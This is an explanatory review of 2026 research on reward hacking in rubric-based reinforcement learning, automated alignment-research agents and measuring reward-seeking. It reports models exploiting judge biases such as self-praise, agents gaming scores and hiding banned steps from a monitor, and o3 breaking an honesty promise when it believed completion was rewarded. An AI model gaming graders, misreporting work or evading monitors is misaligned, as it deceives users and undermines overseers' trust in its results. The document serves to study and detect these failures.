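*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 7B model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much better one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies later marked the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between their marks and the training judge's came from the judges.

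Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three stronger judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the model's apparent new progress was false. The false share may be higher, because a criterion counted as met if even one of the three judges voted for it. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

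The weak judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the rubric asked for three. It gave credit for claims that answers implied but never stated. It accepted a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

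Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect, without another judge, when improvement had stopped. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood should rise as the model learns to meet the rubric. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. With the weak judge, the training reward was still rising at the end of the run, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

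### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced known biases. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. They tried each with an instruction-following dataset and with HealthBench, making eight runs in all.

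The model exploited the planted bias in six of the eight. The table shows the step at which hacking began:

| Planted bias | Instruction following | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings | No hacking | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Format | 301 | No hacking |

The model discovered a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers early in training. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the model took over 450 steps to discover that it was rewarded. After discovering a bias, the model usually exploited it quickly, except for the special format, which it had difficulty producing.

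The self-praise bonus did the most damage. Training with it lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the ordinary judge raised the score to 47.4. No sign of this problem appeared in the first 300 steps.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether other language models could use the training logs to find when hacking began, without being told which bias was present. Their best system compared early and late answers, tested possible explanations and narrowed down the starting point. It detected all six cases, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three.

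These experiments show how a model finds and exploits a bias, but not how common each bias is in real judges.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger models to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original. When given the rubric, these models preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78%.

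On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but much less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less accurate (−0.85). The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether the content was correct or the answer avoided something undesirable. A model can earn most of the reward by writing more, and as the answers grew longer, they contained more false claims.

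Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or bore the reader. Yoshida's battery reward had an ideal level, but few rubric criteria define how much is enough.

HealthBench's rubrics have a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of their weight on things an answer should contain. Some of the gains that Motwani and colleagues report could therefore come from padding. Length was probably less of a problem in their stories, which were limited to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), or several hundred words.

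### Removing criteria at random

If a model hacks a rubric because the criteria never change, a trainer could vary them without ordering them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at every training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and it always uses the full rubric for tests.

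On average, removing criteria at random doesn't change which answers training favours, but it adds noise, especially for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers keep an average lead of 3 points, but the first answer's lead is either 0 or 6, while the second's usually stays between 2 and 4. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a generally better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

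They trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, also scored the models' answers to new questions. With ordinary training on medical questions, the 8B model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31% near step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Late in training on science questions, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

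The table shows the stronger judge's average score for the 8B model between steps 400 and 600:

| Criteria removed at each step | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell by 16 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with about 22 points in ordinary training. The peaks were similar, so a trainer who knew exactly when to stop would gain much less from dropout. On medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered everything that mattered.

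Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and removed them as a block, which raised the stronger judge's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all of these comparisons use one training run per setting.

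RcRL puts half of the weight on one criterion, while dropout makes it harder for any single criterion to dominate for long. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which the current answers differ most, and it did worse than ordinary training. This doesn't contradict the results on stories, because RcRL chooses its criteria by schedule and compares answers in pairs. But the extra weight on the newest criterion may not be important for stories either. When Motwani and colleagues removed it, the FictionBench win rate fell only from 73.9% to 72.1%.

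They also tried dropout on stories, with separate scores. It raised the win rate on FictionBench from 57.5% to 65.7% but lowered it on Creative Writing v3 from 61.1% to 55.4%. They didn't combine dropout with pairwise comparison, which would have been the most useful test of whether introducing criteria gradually is better than varying them at random.

### How long can the target keep moving?

The argument for RcRL is that a model has too little time to exploit a criterion before the next one arrives. This argument depends on a supply of new criteria. The thirteenth criterion for stories arrives at step 1,200 and training ends at step 1,300, so the experiment doesn't show what happens once the list runs out and the reward stays fixed, as in ordinary rubric training. At the same pace, a run of 10,000 steps would need 100 criteria, and by the end each older one would have a weight of about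 0.005.

People wrote the 13 criteria for stories, and a fault that none of them covers would not be penalized however often the target moved. *CARE* (2026) argues for updating rubrics during training as new kinds of hacking appear, because the original list may have loopholes or may not cover what the model later learns to do. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins. A language model could in principle keep adding criteria forever, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) warns that when the rubric and the model change together, the criteria can drift away from their original purpose. The rewards that Bailey's Ents inherited could drift in a similar way.

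The judge doesn't change in RcRL. If it favors self-praise whatever the criterion, a new criterion won't remove that advantage. Pairwise comparison limits the advantage, because self-praise gives no story an edge once every story contains it. But a story without it would then lose, so the model would keep including it.

How much this matters depends on how closely judge models agree with people, which varies with the question. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, on medical and science criteria, each of their three stronger judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and human annotators agreed about 72% of the time on which of two research proposals was more original, based on only about 60 comparisons.

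Agreement on stories can be much worse. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared scores from people and language models for the same human-written stories. For surprise, the rank correlation was 0.01, so a model's score gave practically no information about how surprising people found a story. Even the statistically significant correlations for other aspects were weak. Originality, the last criterion in the story curriculum, includes unexpected developments, so the frozen 4B judge may have been rewarding something other than what surprises a reader.

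The annotators in Motwani and colleagues' study nevertheless found the trained model's stories more interesting and original 66% of the time. Choosing between two stories may be easier for a judge model than scoring one, as the ablations also suggest. Any two of the three annotators preferred the same story in 77% to 85% of cases, so even a judge model that matched one annotator perfectly would disagree with another in 15% to 23% of cases.

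## Language models as researchers: measurable problems and matters of judgement

In language model research, software can score some work, such as testing whether a new training method makes a model lie less. People have to judge whether an idea deserves months of effort, because no test shows that in advance.

### Ten problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that correct bad behaviour in small open models. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks (standard tests) already measure:

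| Failure | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
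| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

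1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a method.
2. It writes a short paper about the method before seeing any result. A monitoring model checks the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and shares the result with all five agents.

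The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark closes half the gap to 1, a share of 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares from all the benchmarks. Shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.27, but if the last one falls to 0, so does the overall score. Crafter's score adds 1 to each percentage to prevent this. Chen and colleagues wanted a zero on one benchmark to make the overall score zero, because a method should improve every benchmark. They also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

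The agents raised the score for all ten failures. In every case, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a variety of graded tasks was useful here.

Chen and colleagues found that agents had tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or they hid a banned step from the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

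### Comparing the agents with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours. On all seven, the best automated method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

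The conditions were very unequal, since the researchers couldn't improve their proposals after submitting them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Taking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurements had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

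They also started each of 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Agents may not need a good starting idea if they can test one within an hour and drop it.

The agents relied heavily on existing research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. When the researchers accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel, the winning method for power seeking did much better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse.

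### When a number gives too little guidance

A score shows whether an experiment worked, but not which experiment to try next. An agent that has never found the exit of a large maze has the same difficulty, even though software would detect its success immediately. Chen and colleagues' agents could start from published methods, and this seems to have helped. In a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21% when the researchers removed the survey of earlier research, though each version was run only once. An agent asked to invent a training method unlike any in the literature would have much less earlier work to build on, even with a perfectly reliable score.

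### Choosing the better proposal

Researchers call the ability to choose what to try next "taste". In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models have it by showing them two proposals for AI safety research and asking which one experienced researchers had preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time.

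Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

Even the 60% could be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently on the 92 pairs, the best score would have been about 60% on average. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time, which is evidence of real skill. Later models in the same comparison, such as Claude Opus 5, scored lower.

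One source of error was the question that accompanied each proposal. The models focused on how well a proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

The test also has a weaker standard of success than the benchmarks for deception or jailbreaks. The researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more for discussion, and their scores record opinions, not how the projects turned out. *TastyBench* tried a more objective measure, the rate at which a paper collects citations. Models predicted this rate badly, but the researchers who built *TastyBench* suspect that citations are a poor measure of taste.

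Such judgements would make a weak reward. The formula for the gap between judging and writing stories also applies here, assuming the researchers' choices are correct. A judge who picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time raises average quality by only 10% of the typical difference between them, compared with 27% for a judge who is right 77% of the time.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents detect, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then be confident in a system that isn't safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk with benchmarks that the agents couldn't see, but researchers can't build a benchmark for a failure they haven't thought of.

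### What o3 learned from graded tasks

A trainer who can't grade research as a whole could grade many smaller tasks and hope that good habits carry over. But the model might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The agent that circled the lagoon in *CoastRunners* exploited its reward, but presumably had no notion of a grader.

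Ordinary tests can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what users want, because both motives then lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leaders, prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might like double quotation marks in code and users single ones.
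2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

The documents described preferences but not how a model responded to them, so the copies had no example to imitate. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

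They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
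| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded completing the task. Its honesty therefore depended strongly on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 sets of tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the model's preference changed comparatively little.

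These measurements come from one training run, and the experiment did not compare varied training with narrow training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear, so this kind of training does not always produce the rise seen in o3.

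### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

The idea that variety itself encourages reward-seeking is so far a prediction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for how training makes some traits of a model more common, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

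As a simplified example, suppose a trainer can run 10,000 practice attempts. With ten tasks, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, enough to learn a separate trick for every task. With 1,000 tasks, it gets only ten attempts at each, too few to learn most of these tricks. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts, however the trainer divides them.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end.

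But doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety should favour it over narrow tricks too. Whether the reward favours satisfying the grader over doing what the user wants depends on the quality of the graders. Suppose graders reward the right behaviour in 98 of 100 tasks and the wrong behaviour in the other two. A model that always does what users want would score 98, while one that always satisfies the grader would score 100. If the graders were right on every task, both would score 100, and the reward would not favour either strategy.

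### Adding more tasks to a curriculum

Training on more varied tasks usually corrects a model that has learned the wrong thing. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin happened to be. A trainer could fix this by adding levels with the coin elsewhere, because running right would then stop earning reward. Adding tasks may not correct a reward-seeker, because a model that correctly predicts what each new grader will reward also earns full reward on the new tasks.

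A curriculum's teacher wouldn't detect the problem either, because its success rates come from the same graders. It would record a task as mastered whether the model had done what users wanted or had only satisfied the grader.

Training on broader tasks can still improve behaviour. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. One open model improved in areas outside its training and on separate alignment tests, but other models improved much less. A model that seeks reward could also score well on such tests by recognising what they reward, so higher scores alone don't show which motive the model has learned.

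Researchers could test the prediction directly by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 graded tasks with the same total compute, then applying Højmark and colleagues' method to each copy. They could give a second set of copies the same number of attempts per task, to separate the effect of variety from the effect of less practice at each task. Until someone runs such an experiment, trainers have empirical evidence that a wider range of benchmarks can make improvements generalise, but only a theoretical argument that a wider range of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely.
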